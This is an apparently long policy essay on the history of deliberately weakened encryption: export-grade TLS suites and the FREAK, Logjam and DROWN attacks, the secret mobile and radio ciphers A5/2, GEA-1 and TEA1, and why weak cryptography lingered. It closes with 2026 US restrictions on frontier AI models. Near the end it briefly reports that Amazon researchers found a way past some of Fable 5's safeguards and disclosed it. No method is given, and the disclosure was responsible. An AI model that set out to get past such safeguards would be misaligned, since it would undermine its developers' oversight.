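A 512-bit RSA key was never very safe from a wealthy attacker. In the mid-1990s, while the export limit was in force, one group of researchers concluded that any organisation willing to spend a few million dollars could break one. Another team publicly broke one for the first time in August 1999, five months before the United States lifted most of the restrictions. The team noted that keys of this size often protected online commerce, at least outside the United States.

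After that, breaking a 512-bit key became much cheaper. A 2013 demonstration on rented Amazon computers took 44 hours and cost $241. In March 2015, breaking the FREAK keys took 7.5 hours and cost $104 each. That October, Valenta, Cohney and colleagues reported in *Factoring as a Service* that they could break a key in under four hours for $75. Goodin (2015), in *Breaking 512-bit RSA with Amazon EC2 is a cinch*, wrote that even a computing novice could follow their published method. Their survey still found 512-bit keys in use for websites, email and remote logins.

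Breaking export-grade keys became easier as computers got faster, software improved, and cloud services let attackers rent a large cluster for an afternoon instead of buying one. Adrian and colleagues reported in 2019 that the most expensive stage of the Logjam preparation took 60,000 core-hours in 2015 but only 9,000 on the same hardware with a 2017 version of the program. With newer machines as well, the preparation time fell from a week to about two days.

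The record for breaking longer keys, measured on challenge numbers built like RSA keys, had stood at 829 bits since 2020. It fell twice in September 2026. On 3 September, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number, which Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates is about as hard as guessing a 74-bit key. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with the help of the company's model Claude. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) explains that in both cases AI coding agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, and used otherwise idle machines. The gain thus came from better engineering of a known method.

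Under the usual formula for the number field sieve, factoring an 896-bit number takes about 250,000 times as much work as factoring a 512-bit one, and a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much as an 896-bit one. Such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of graphics chips in data centres could now break 1,024-bit RSA keys. Breaking a 1,024-bit Diffie-Hellman prime would take five or six times as much work by the Logjam team's figures, but most of that work could be reused against every server that shared the prime.

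### Did anyone use these attacks?

The researchers built working attacks and counted the vulnerable servers, which proves that the attacks were possible but not that anyone else carried them out. No theft has been publicly traced to FREAK, Logjam or DROWN. Criminals had easier ways to steal passwords and card numbers, and most of those methods did not require a position on the victim's network.

However, the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there were none. A victim of FREAK or Logjam would have seen what looked like a normal, secure connection, and the attacker could break the keys on their own computers. DROWN was easier to detect because the main version of the attack involved tens of thousands of connections over an obsolete protocol, but someone would have had to look for them on a service that many operators had probably forgotten.

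There is better evidence that a government has used this kind of attack, though it concerns longer keys. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, and published by the magazine *Der Spiegel* describe how the NSA decrypted VPN traffic. Its systems recorded the handshake and some of the encrypted data, sent them to powerful computers and got back a key. Adrian and colleagues argue that this is what one would expect if the agency could break Diffie-Hellman with a common 1,024-bit prime. The documents list the inputs such an attack would need, and the method seems to have worked on many VPNs without anyone first breaking into the machines at either end.

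The NSA could have afforded it. In 2015 the researchers estimated that hardware able to prepare an attack on one such prime each year would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and they later lowered this to about $13 million. The programme that includes the NSA had a budget of $10.5 billion in 2012. But the researchers call their explanation "not dispositive", since the NSA may have had another way to decrypt the traffic. One of the documents mentions a router implant that also let the agency decrypt VPN traffic. The implant worked without recording the handshake, so it was probably a separate method.

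Even if the researchers are right, the 1,024-bit Diffie-Hellman keys were not export-grade. An agency that could break them would have had little trouble with 512-bit keys, so it could have used a downgrade attack if it knew of one. But the leaked documents describe only passive listening, and FREAK and Logjam require the attacker to alter messages between browser and server.

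## Deliberately weakened ciphers in mobile phones and emergency radios

The TLS standard listed the web's export-grade cipher suites by name, so anyone could look them up. The engineers who designed Europe's mobile phone and emergency radio systems also had to meet export rules, and they produced three weak ciphers, A5/2, GEA-1 and TEA1, but kept the designs secret. Buyers had no way to find out that GEA-1's 64-bit key gave only 40 bits of protection and TEA1's 80-bit key only 32.

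### A5/2: a weak phone cipher that exposed calls made with stronger ones

GSM, the digital phone system that networks began to introduce in the early 1990s, encrypts calls on the radio link between a phone and the nearest base station. Export rules restricted its original cipher, A5/1, so as GSM spread beyond Europe its designers added a weaker one, A5/2, that they could export freely. They showed both designs only to companies that signed a confidentiality agreement. In 1999 Briceno reverse-engineered both ciphers from an ordinary phone, and the results appeared on the internet. Other researchers broke A5/2 immediately, but their method worked only if the attacker already knew part of what the phone was sending.

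*Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication* (Barkan, Biham and Keller, 2008), the full version of a 2003 paper, described an attack without that requirement. After a few hours of one-time preparation, a personal computer could find the key in under a second from a few dozen milliseconds of encrypted conversation.

The paper also showed that A5/2 endangered everyone whose phone supported it, even if their network didn't use it. GSM used the same key whichever cipher the network chose, and a phone could not check that it was talking to a real network. An attacker with a fake base station could therefore make the phone switch briefly to A5/2, recover the key, and use it to decrypt a call that the real network had encrypted with A5/1. Calls encrypted with the newer A5/3, whose design was public and much stronger, were vulnerable too because A5/3 used the same key. The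 attack added less than a second to a step for which GSM allowed 12 seconds, so the network was unlikely to detect the delay.

The attack also worked on old calls. Someone could record an encrypted conversation and approach the phone with a fake base station years later, perhaps when its owner was in another country. If the station sent the same random number the network had sent before the original call, the phone would calculate the same key again. Mobile data was vulnerable in the same way.

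By 2003, it was publicly known that merely supporting a weak cipher could expose users of a strong one. Researchers demonstrated the same problem on the web 12 years later with the FREAK attack.

The export rules were only partly to blame, because they led to the weak cipher but did not require GSM to reuse keys. Barkan and colleagues recommended giving A5/3 keys unrelated to those of the older ciphers, which would have protected A5/3 calls even on phones that kept A5/2. Their paper also described an attack on A5/1 that a medium-sized organisation could afford, so removing A5/2 would have stopped amateurs more than governments. According to the paper's 2008 version, two industry groups were working to remove A5/2 from phones because of the research.

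### GEA-1: a 64-bit key with 40 bits of strength

GPRS gave many people their first mobile internet connection in the early 2000s. An expert group at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) designed its first cipher, GEA-1, in 1998. Six organisations spent 429 working days on the cipher. In its report on the work, ETSI said that the cipher should be "generally exportable" and that it gave adequate protection against eavesdropping, but did not specify the export limits it had to meet.

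Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021) published the first full analysis in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*. They got the design from a source who wanted to stay anonymous, and confirmed that it was genuine by testing it with commercial phones. GEA-1 uses the key to fill three registers, small stores of bits inside the cipher. Two of the registers hold 64 bits between them, so they should have close to 2^64 possible starting states, but Beierle and colleagues found only 2^40.

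An attacker therefore needed about 16.8 million times less work than a key of that length should require. On a cluster of four server processors, the researchers recovered a key in 25 minutes on average, after half an hour of reusable preparation. Eavesdroppers would also need to know 65 bits of the traffic in advance, which they could get from the predictable parts of internet data.

To test whether the designers could have done this by accident, the researchers generated a million random versions of the two registers and measured how many bits of strength each version lost. About 99.8% lost fewer than five bits. The largest loss was nine bits, in five versions, whereas GEA-1 loses 24. Each additional bit of loss made a version roughly four times rarer. If that pattern continued, a loss of 24 bits would occur about once in 200 trillion tries.

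The circumstances also suggested intent. A 1998 French decree relaxed the rules for encryption that an attacker could break in at most 2^40 attempts, which is exactly GEA-1's strength. The decree is an imperfect explanation, though, because that exemption covered using and importing encryption, not exporting it, and a separate clause already exempted ordinary mobile phones. GEA-2 is better evidence, because it followed about a year later, when export rules had eased, and lacks GEA-1's weakness. The best attack that Beierle and colleagues found on GEA-2 would have taken their cluster about four months.

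ETSI then largely settled whether GEA-1 had been deliberately weakened. TechSpot's *New report finds early cellphone encryption algorithm was intentionally weakened by design* quotes an ETSI spokesperson as saying that "we followed export control regulations that limited the strength of GEA-1".

In the early 2000s few websites used TLS, so an eavesdropper on a GEA-1 network could have read nearly everything a phone sent. The first public warning came in 2011, when the researchers Nohl and Melette broke GEA-1 on stage in under 15 minutes, without publishing the details. They reported that most operators then used GEA-1 or GEA-2 and some used no encryption.

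ETSI banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013. Beierle and colleagues tested six models released from 2016 to 2018 and found that all of them still supported it. The models were the iPhone 8 and XR, the Samsung Galaxy S9, the Nokia 3.1, the Huawei P9 lite and the OnePlus 6T. Their radio chips came from five manufacturers, so the oversight extended beyond one company.

By then network operators had moved away from GEA-1. In a survey of 100 operators that Beierle and colleagues cite, none preferred GEA-1, 58 preferred the stronger GEA-3, and 38 preferred no encryption, so the quality of the cipher made no difference to their customers. But phones that still accepted GEA-1 were vulnerable in much the same way as phones with A5/2. On networks that used GSM's older method of authentication, an attacker with a fake base station could make the phone use GEA-1, then recover the key of an earlier session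 that GEA-3 had protected. Barkan and colleagues had described this kind of attack 18 years earlier.

The researchers reported their findings to the industry before publishing. From January 2021, almost eight years after the ban, the body that certifies phones had tests to check that new models do not support GEA-1. Ruhr University Bochum (2021), where several of the researchers worked, reported that ETSI had also decided to drop GEA-2 from future smartphones.

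### TEA1: an 80-bit key with 32 bits of strength

TETRA is a European radio standard from the 1990s for police, emergency services and armed forces. Railways, ports, pipelines and electricity companies use it too, both for talking and for sending commands to equipment. It came with four secret ciphers, each with an 80-bit key:

- TEA1, for general use anywhere in the world
- TEA2, for emergency services in Europe
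- TEA3, for emergency services elsewhere
- TEA4, also for general use, though few networks adopted it.

Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, of the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue, extracted the first three TEA ciphers from a Motorola radio. In *All cops are broadcasting* (2023), they reported that TEA1 compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it, which they called an obviously deliberate weakening. Their program tried every 32-bit key in 52 seconds on an ordinary graphics card. At the same speed, trying every 80-bit key would take about 460 million years. TEA1 was weaker than the 40-bit browser encryption of the 1990s, which had 256 times as many possible keys.

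An eavesdropper could use the weakness to decrypt live or recorded traffic without transmitting anything. With the key, an attacker could also encrypt forged messages. The researchers told the Dutch government's cyber security centre about the weakness in December 2021 and held back publication for more than a year to let manufacturers prepare fixes. Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST* (2023) dates the public announcement to 24 July 2023 and the release of the ciphers' code to 9 August.

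The researchers reported five vulnerabilities, not all of which came from export rules. They rated two as critical: the weakness in TEA1 and a flaw in the way radios keep time with the network. The timing flaw could let an attacker decrypt messages whichever cipher the radios used, so a European police force with the strong TEA2 was also exposed. Manufacturers could fix that flaw by updating the radios, but nobody could repair TEA1 without making it incompatible with existing equipment.

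ETSI (2023) replied, in a joint statement with the industry association TCCA, that export regulations "determine the strength of the encryption" and that it did not consider this a backdoor. It recommended adding end-to-end encryption, which protects a message from one radio to the other, and pointed to new ciphers it had released in October 2022. It also said it knew of no attacks on working networks. The researchers told Dark Reading that this meant little, because someone who only listens leaves nothing to detect.

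In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired ETSI's TETRA committee, told the journalist Zetter that if the TEA1 key "had 80 bits of entropy, it wouldn't be exportable". A separate ETSI group of cryptographers, some of whom worked for governments, designed the cipher. The engineers developing TETRA learned of the shorter key only when they received the finished software.

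Murgatroyd's view that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier is hard to believe. The computer that an MIT student used against Netscape's browser in January 1996 would have tried every 32-bit key in about an hour and a half. TEA1 might have taken somewhat longer to test than Netscape's cipher, but not long enough to make it safe. TEA1's protection in the 1990s was that few people knew how it worked.

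The weak cipher, TEA1, also went to European users. ETSI reserved TEA2 for emergency services and the military, so a European power company could not buy it. In their December 2023 talk *All cops are broadcasting*, Wetzels, Meijer and Bokslag described how TEA1 had spread throughout Europe. According to Murgatroyd, some suppliers wanted to sell TEA3 outside Europe but had to sell TEA1 because export officials refused permission.

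#### The recommended fix had a weak version too

In August 2025 the same researchers presented the first public analysis of the end-to-end encryption that people add to TETRA. Thinkst's *2 Cops 2 Broadcasting* (2025), a summary of the talk, lists seven vulnerabilities in TETRA and this encryption, three of them critical. One intentionally weak version of the encryption cut a 128-bit key to 56 bits, according to Meijer and colleagues. The United States chose the same key length as its threshold for easier exports in 1996, though the match may be a coincidence.

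An organisation that followed ETSI's advice could therefore have replaced one secretly weakened product with another. It would still have been better off, since trying every 56-bit key takes 16.8 million times as much work as trying every 32-bit key. ETSI said the end-to-end encryption was not part of its standard. *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked*, aggregoctt's repost of a press report, says a TCCA group produced it. TCCA had also co-signed the 2023 statement recommending end-to-end encryption.

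The talk also addressed a disagreement from 2023, when Murgatroyd told Zetter that reading messages was very different from sending false ones, which he thought TETRA's authentication would make much harder. The 2025 programme included a demonstration of sending false data over the kind of network that controls industrial equipment, an attack that had previously been theoretical.

On 3 November 2026, OffSeq's *A primer on TETRA mission-critical radio network authentication flaws* drew attention to a new Midnight Blue analysis of the radio network used by Taiwan's high-speed railway. The analysis covers authentication, the way radios and networks check each other's identity, which is separate from cipher strength.

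### Weaknesses in the open and weaknesses in secret

| Cipher | Key length | Actual strength | Designed | Weakness became public | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5/2 | 64 bits | Key found in under a second | Late 1980s or early 1990s | 1999, with a much faster attack in 2003 | Industry was removing it from phones by 2007 |
| GEA-1 | 64 bits | 40 bits | 1998 | Demonstration in 2011, full analysis in 2021 | Banned from new phones in 2013, with certification tests from January 2021 |
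| TEA1 | 80 bits | 32 bits | Mid-1990s | July 2023 | No withdrawal date, but replacement ciphers since October 2022 |

Secrecy delayed the discovery of these weaknesses by decades. Anyone could learn that Netscape's export browser used 40-bit keys, but the full analysis of GEA-1 came 23 years after its design, and the public learned about TEA1's weakness after more than 25 years.

During that time, customers could not make up for a weakness they didn't know about. A company that knew its radios had 32-bit keys could have added its own encryption or kept sensitive matters off the air. Murgatroyd argued that customers were responsible for checking that a product was secure enough for them, and that they should have realized from the existence of several ciphers that some were stronger. He agreed when Zetter objected that a salesperson would mention only the cipher the customer was allowed to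 buy. An ETSI spokeswoman said the manufacturers knew about the shorter key and could have advised their customers. Meijer and colleagues wrote that the confidentiality agreements had kept users uninformed.

Restricted users of AI models may or may not know when they are getting weaker answers. Users of Fable 5 know when the weaker fallback model has answered, and can look for help elsewhere. If a provider weakened its answers without telling its customers, they would know as little as the owners of TEA1 radios did.

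Obscurity, which Murgatroyd called "a way of maintaining security", can stop criminals from exploiting a weakness they have never heard of. But this works only while the design stays secret, and manufacturers had put these ciphers in millions of devices. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had received TEA1 from an anonymous source and noticed the same flaw as Midnight Blue, but did not intend to publish it. If academics could get the design that way, foreign intelligence agencies probably could too. Lotus Notes was safer in this respect, because using the NSA's shortcut required a private key, while anyone who knew TEA1's design could use its shortcut.

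But openness did not get rid of the web's export-grade suites. It did help people respond, because anyone could scan for vulnerable servers and their operators could switch off the suites in days. The comparison with the secret ciphers isn't quite fair, because those were built into phones and radios, which are slower and more expensive to change than a server's settings. TEA1 would have been hard to replace even if everyone had known about it from the start.

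The secret weakening also made people suspicious of ETSI's other ciphers. *All cops are broadcasting* reports an oddity, possibly a copying error, in a table inside TEA3, the cipher for emergency services outside Europe. One cryptographer told Zetter that it "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor" and expected a published attack within a year. British government cryptographers assured Murgatroyd that it was harmless, but after TEA1 people had little reason to trust a government's assurance. Gregor Leander, who helped expose GEA-1, examined the table and saw no practical way to exploit it.

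ETSI had planned to keep its new TETRA ciphers secret as well, which Murgatroyd said governments had strongly recommended. ETSI (2023) reversed that plan within months, announcing on 14 November that its TETRA committee had agreed unanimously to publish all the ciphers for the radio link, old and new, and to let academics test them.

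## Why weak encryption outlived the rules, and what removing it cost

Strong encryption spread quickly once American companies could export it. In January 2000, the month the United States lifted most of its restrictions, more than 40% of secure websites outside the country offered only weak encryption, according to Netcraft's *Most sites ready for SSL progress*. In a later survey of the 20,000 most popular secure sites, Netcraft found fewer than 40 that offered only weak encryption.

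But adding strong cipher suites to a server or browser doesn't remove the weak ones. *Coming of Age* (Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues, 2018) analysed records of 319 billion connections from universities and research networks, mostly in North America, between 2012 and 2018. In 2012, the connecting program still offered export-grade suites in 28% of connections, although almost nobody needed them. By early 2018 the share had fallen to 1%, and only 677 of roughly 10 billion connections that year used one.

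### Why the weak suites stayed

Browsers and websites usually keep old encryption in case the other side needs it. Browser makers worry that if they refuse to connect to outdated sites, people will switch to a rival browser that still does. Website operators worry about losing visitors with old software. Kotzias and colleagues pointed out that millions of phones still ran Android 2.3, which supports nothing newer than TLS 1.0, and that many printers and other connected devices never receive security updates.

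Compatibility with old software was a poor reason to keep export-grade suites. A phone with Android 2.3 could use 128-bit keys. Only software from around 2000 or earlier was limited to 40 bits, and very little of it can still have been in use by 2015. Most operators had probably never considered whether they needed the suites. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016), a conference talk by one of the Logjam researchers, described the conventional advice that servers should support every cipher.

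Administrators also tend to leave a server's settings alone or copy them from elsewhere. *Operationalising Post Quantum TLS Automated Configuration Profiling and Hybrid PQC Deployment* (2026) covers 3,603 server configurations that list their own ciphers. Of these, 37.6% included at least one weak entry, a category that includes export suites and several other obsolete methods. The study attributes this to copying from outdated sources. Some of the entries left in place may do nothing, since newer versions of the OpenSSL library no longer contain the export suites.

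Bugs also persist in code that hardly anyone runs. Ordinary browsing never ran the code that wrongly accepted FREAK's short keys, so users had no reason to complain about it. Some administrators had switched off SSL 2's ciphers before DROWN and thought they were safe, but a bug in OpenSSL let connections use those ciphers anyway. Kotzias and colleagues found conferencing servers that chose a 40-bit suite when the client had offered a 128-bit one. The TLS standard forbids this, yet at least some of the connections went ahead.

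Owners of phones and radios could not remove a weak cipher just by editing a list. A TETRA user who stopped using TEA1 would have lost contact with any radio that had no other cipher.

### How fast people patched

The share of vulnerable servers fell sharply but very unevenly within a week of FREAK becoming public in March 2015. The table combines the scans by Durumeric and colleagues with the figures in Adrian's talk.

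| Attack | Servers scanned | Vulnerable when announced | Vulnerable later |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | With trusted certificates | 36.7% | 6.5% after a week, 1.8% after a year |
| FREAK | All HTTPS | 26.3% | 11.8% after a week |
| FREAK | Million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% after a week |
| DROWN | With trusted certificates | 22% | 16% after 25 days |
| DROWN | All HTTPS | 33% | 28% after 25 days |
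| DROWN | Million most popular domains | 25% | 15% after 25 days |

Content delivery networks could change the settings of many servers with trusted certificates at once, but most other site owners had to act individually. A week after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues' list of vulnerable popular sites still included those of the US Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the University of Michigan, where the researchers worked. Weeks later, more than 2 million servers were still vulnerable, according to a count from Royal Holloway, University of London, reported by SecurityWeek.

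Logjam affected fewer servers to begin with, and by August 2016 only about 1% still accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman, Adrian said in an interview with Threatpost (2016). Adrian explained that FREAK and Logjam weren't difficult to fix because it meant changing a list of ciphers. To fix DROWN, a company might have to track down an old program on a different server or in another country. DROWN was also so complicated that publicity did less to get people to act.

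Some servers still support SSL 2, the protocol behind DROWN. Kopriva (2025), in *Positive trends related to public IP ranges from the year 2025*, counted about 145,000 such web servers in December 2025, down from more than 320,000 that January. The counts are approximate and come from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Kopriva's *SSL 2.0 turns 30 this Sunday* (2025), which also included mail and other services, reported nearly 423,000 addresses with SSL 2 in February, more than half of them in the United States, Kazakhstan and Tunisia. Kopriva was more worried about the machines than the protocol, because a device that still supports SSL 2 has probably gone without updates for over a decade and is likely to have many other security holes.

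Few of these servers matter to ordinary web users. The SANS Internet Storm Center reported that in June 2024 the security company Qualys found SSL 2 on only 171, or 0.1%, of the popular sites it scans. The Shadowserver Foundation, which warns network owners about insecure machines, still has a report for servers that accept export-grade RSA, but it rates the problem as low severity.

### Repairs to browsers and to TLS

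Browser makers could stop Logjam's 512-bit attack by refusing short primes. This broke very little, because hardly any popular site would have used such a prime in a normal connection. Browser makers had not done this earlier because nobody expected a modern connection to end up with a 512-bit prime. By August 2016 the main browsers refused short primes, and visitors to a site that offered nothing stronger got an error page. Refusing 1,024-bit primes was harder because many sites relied on them. Browser makers planned to phase those out gradually, and a test version of Chrome had already dropped this form of Diffie-Hellman.

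A different kind of downgrade took longer to fix because the fault was in servers that browser makers didn't control. When a browser offers a version of TLS that a server doesn't support, the server is supposed to choose an older one. Some servers ended the connection instead, so browsers tried again with an older version. By blocking the first attempts, an attacker could make a browser fall back to SSL 3, which the POODLE attack of 2014 could partly decrypt.

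The repair, published in April 2015 as the internet standard RFC 7507, has the browser add a special value to its list of cipher suites whenever it retries with an older protocol version. A server that supports a newer version ends the connection when it receives this value. Old servers ignore entries they don't recognise, so browsers could add the value safely. But SSL Labs' *SSL Pulse*, a monthly survey of popular sites, explains that the repair protects a connection only if both sides support it. It also doesn't stop FREAK or Logjam, in which the attacker changes the cipher suite but not the version.

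The lasting solution was for browsers to stop retrying with older protocol versions, but they could do this only once few servers needed it. TLS 1.2 came out in 2008, but most browsers did not support it until the end of 2013. Ristić (2016) wrote that faulty servers became increasingly rare after that, because their owners had a few years to notice that modern browsers couldn't connect properly. Chrome stopped falling back to SSL 3 in November 2014 and Firefox in March 2015.

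TLS 1.3, begun in 2014, dealt with the problem more thoroughly. It cut the permitted cipher suites from several hundred to five and removed the RSA key exchange that FREAK and DROWN had exploited. The server now signs everything the two sides have sent so far, including the list of cipher suites, so an attacker can no longer switch suites unnoticed, which Logjam relied on.

TLS 1.3 also protects connections that still use an older version. If a server that supports TLS 1.3 agrees to TLS 1.2 or below, it puts a fixed pattern in the random number it sends. A browser that supports TLS 1.3 ends the connection when it finds the pattern, because the two should have agreed on TLS 1.3. In a TLS 1.2 connection with Diffie-Hellman, the server signs this random number, so an attacker can't remove the pattern. The old RSA key exchange has no such signature, so the protection doesn't work there.

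The TLS 1.3 standard was not finished until August 2018, partly because equipment between browsers and servers, such as corporate security filters, blocked any connection labeled as version 1.3. Kotzias and colleagues described the workaround, in which the browser labels the connection TLS 1.2 and lists the versions it actually supports in a separate field. Chrome's makers turned on TLS 1.3 by default in 2017, turned it off again, and only later were able to leave it on.

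TLS 1.3 spread quickly once the big hosting companies and browser makers adopted it. *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) found that 89% of the roughly 647,000 popular sites with a recorded version connected using TLS 1.3, and only 106 connected using TLS 1.0. Each site was offered a modern version, so some may still accept older versions from older browsers or devices. In one test in *Measurement Study of Post-Quantum Readiness of Internet* (2026), a device still connected using TLS 1.2 for that reason.

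Helme credits much of the progress to defaults set by a few large companies. The same is true of the spread of key exchange designed to resist quantum computers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that, in repeated scans of the same domains, the share of sites using it by default rose from 31% to 49% in eight months. Unlike removing an old method, adding a better one doesn't risk cutting anyone off.

### What the repairs cost

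Within days of the FREAK announcement, Microsoft, Google, Apple and Opera had to issue browser updates, and the developers of all the affected encryption libraries released fixes in 2015. Website operators then had to change their settings, install the updates and check that nothing else had stopped working. There seems to be no reliable estimate of what all these repairs cost.

The number of servers repaired is a poor measure of the work involved. In the first week after FREAK, the number of vulnerable servers with trusted certificates fell by about 4 million, but a content delivery network can change thousands of machines at once. In the first 25 days after DROWN, the number of vulnerable HTTPS servers fell by only about 1.7 million, but each repair probably took more work because somebody had to find out which machines shared a key and whether an old mail server still needed SSL 2.

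Most of the cost of removing A5/2 and GEA-1 from mobile phones became part of the normal cost of designing and selling new models. Because people replace their phones often, few would have paid extra for a repair.

Radios were probably the most expensive to fix, at least per user. A railway or power company that uses TEA1 can move to ETSI's newer ciphers, which may mean replacing radios, or it can add end-to-end encryption to the equipment it has. Radios that need to communicate with each other all have to change at the same time. Companies that bought the end-to-end encryption with a 56-bit key may have to pay twice. There appears to be no public total of these costs, even for a single country.

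Even with complete accounts, it would be hard to say how much of the cost of removing weak encryption was due to the export rules. Operators should have removed SSL 2 anyway, because it had serious flaws unrelated to key length. TLS 1.3 also made connections faster and more private, so only a small part of its development addressed export-grade encryption. TEA1 is a clearer case, since ETSI attributes the cipher's strength to export regulations.

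### Would weak encryption have lingered anyway?

Plenty of other obsolete cryptography lasted just as long without any law requiring it. SSL 3 is a good comparison because its replacement, TLS 1.0, came out in 1999, a year before the United States relaxed its export rules. In September 2015 more than 45% of servers still supported SSL 3, a larger share than had accepted export-grade RSA that March. Almost a quarter still did in May 2018, a share Kotzias and colleagues called "embarrassingly high", although the POODLE attack had made the danger public four years earlier.

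SHA-1 had nothing to do with the export limits either. It reduces a document to a short fingerprint, which certificate issuers then sign. An attacker who can make two documents with the same fingerprint may be able to forge a certificate. Researchers published a theoretical attack in 2005, but ten years later just under half of popular secure sites still used SHA-1 certificates, according to *TLS scan results for March 2015* (Kario, 2015).

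RC4 is a less clean comparison, because no rule required the 128-bit form that websites were using in 2013, though the export rules had favoured the 40-bit form and may have made RC4 more popular. In March 2013, researchers showed that RC4 leaked information at any key length. Many operators had only recently switched to it, on expert advice, to avoid a different attack. Chrome and Microsoft's browsers dropped RC4 in May 2015, and Safari did so in September 2016. In October 2016, *Web Compatibility and TLS* (avadacatavra, 2016) found that 24% of sites still accepted RC4 and 87% accepted triple DES, a slow cipher from the 1970s.

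The same neglect occurs in systems that phone companies introduced after the export limits ended. *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026) found that in 2024 phones and operators commonly secured Wi-Fi calling with key exchanges that were already outdated by 2015 standards. Attackers could force phones with one large manufacturer's chips to use a weak method that the phones should have refused, much as they could with browsers in FREAK. At least 13 operators, with 140 million customers in total, apparently shared the same set of private keys.

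So the export rules explain little of the delay. SSL 3 lasted just as long without such rules to prolong its use. Once a weak method is in widely used software, it can easily stay there for 15 years, whatever its origin. The rules may still have added to the delay, because Server Gated Cryptography gave banks a reason to keep the export suites, and the 2000 reform did not require anyone to remove them.

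The rules do explain why such weak encryption existed in the first place. Engineers adopted RC4, SHA-1 and triple DES because they thought them good enough, and learned of the problems later, whereas the designers of the export suites knew from the start that the suites were weak. Without the legal limit, those designers would have had little reason to put 40-bit keys into SSL, though some sites might have chosen 512-bit RSA keys anyway to save computing time. Adrian argued that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules before the designers of SSL 3 had to comply with them. This is probably right, since the attack depended on a protocol message that existed only to deliver short keys.

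Once people paid attention, the export suites were also easier to remove than other forms of weak encryption. Among servers with trusted certificates, support for export-grade RSA fell from 36.7% to 1.8% in about a year, while support for SSL 3 fell by only about half in nearly three years. Hardly anyone still depended on the export suites, so operators could have removed them much earlier with little disruption. If the 2000 reform had asked companies to switch them off in new versions, it might have prevented much of the later exposure.

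### Four conditions for lasting harm

The history suggests four conditions under which a deliberately weakened product keeps causing harm after the reason for weakening it has gone. These conditions come from only a few cases, all of which went wrong, so they are more useful as questions to ask about a new rule than as predictors of its effects.

1. Common products contained the weak version. Browsers, servers and phones carried it to people who had never been restricted and had no idea they had it. A separate export edition that only foreign customers installed would have disappeared when they upgraded.

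2. An outsider could cause its use, as in the three web attacks and the attack on phones that supported A5/2. This condition matters for people who also have a strong version. Owners of TEA1 radios were exposed every time they used them, and nobody had to trick them into it.

3. Nobody was both able and motivated to remove it. Server operators could have switched off the export suites in minutes but saw no danger in them. Users had the most to lose and could do nothing about a server's settings. The content delivery networks had the power all along, and they used it within days once FREAK gave them a reason.

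4. Breaking it became cheaper. A 512-bit RSA key took seven months to break in 1999, according to an article on the mailing list Information Security News (2015), but only hours by 2015. For TEA1 the computing was cheap from the start, and what changed was that outsiders learned how the cipher worked.

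## Who is restricted from frontier AI models, and by whom

A weakened AI model can do lasting harm only if people use it, so it matters who has lost access to the strongest models and what they had to use instead. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from two frontier models (the most capable at the time) for 18 days. The same month, it also screened the first customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own rules about who can use their models with fewer safeguards, and those rules have lasted longer than either government measure.

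### Who had Mythos before the ban

In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early Mythos model to 12 American technology and finance companies. This began Project Glasswing, which was meant to let important companies find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that about 40 more US software companies joined after Anthropic consulted the security agencies. Anthropic then gave the government a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad, and the government approved it. By early June the programme had roughly 200 members in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

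About 50 of those members were not on the approved list. Anthropic told officials about them afterwards, and one was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. Some reports identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The episode still damaged trust, and the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

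So the government was already vetting foreign customers for the strongest model in the spring, though informally and with Anthropic's cooperation.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners with fewer. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

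Accounts of the next day differ. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad, or to any foreign national anywhere.

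Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the restriction covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Greenberg Traurig warned companies that the order could also cover indirect use, for example when a sales program or coding tool passes a foreign employee's request to Fable 5 without the employee knowing which model answers. Checking nationality at login would therefore not have been enough, and an American company with foreign staff would have had to trace every such connection.

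### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Lutnick justified the order in his letter by citing an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Fortune (2026) also mentions reported worries about unauthorised Chinese access. But Axios noted that Anthropic was already keeping its most advanced models from foreign adversaries. The order therefore mainly added restrictions on people in allied countries and foreigners living in the United States.

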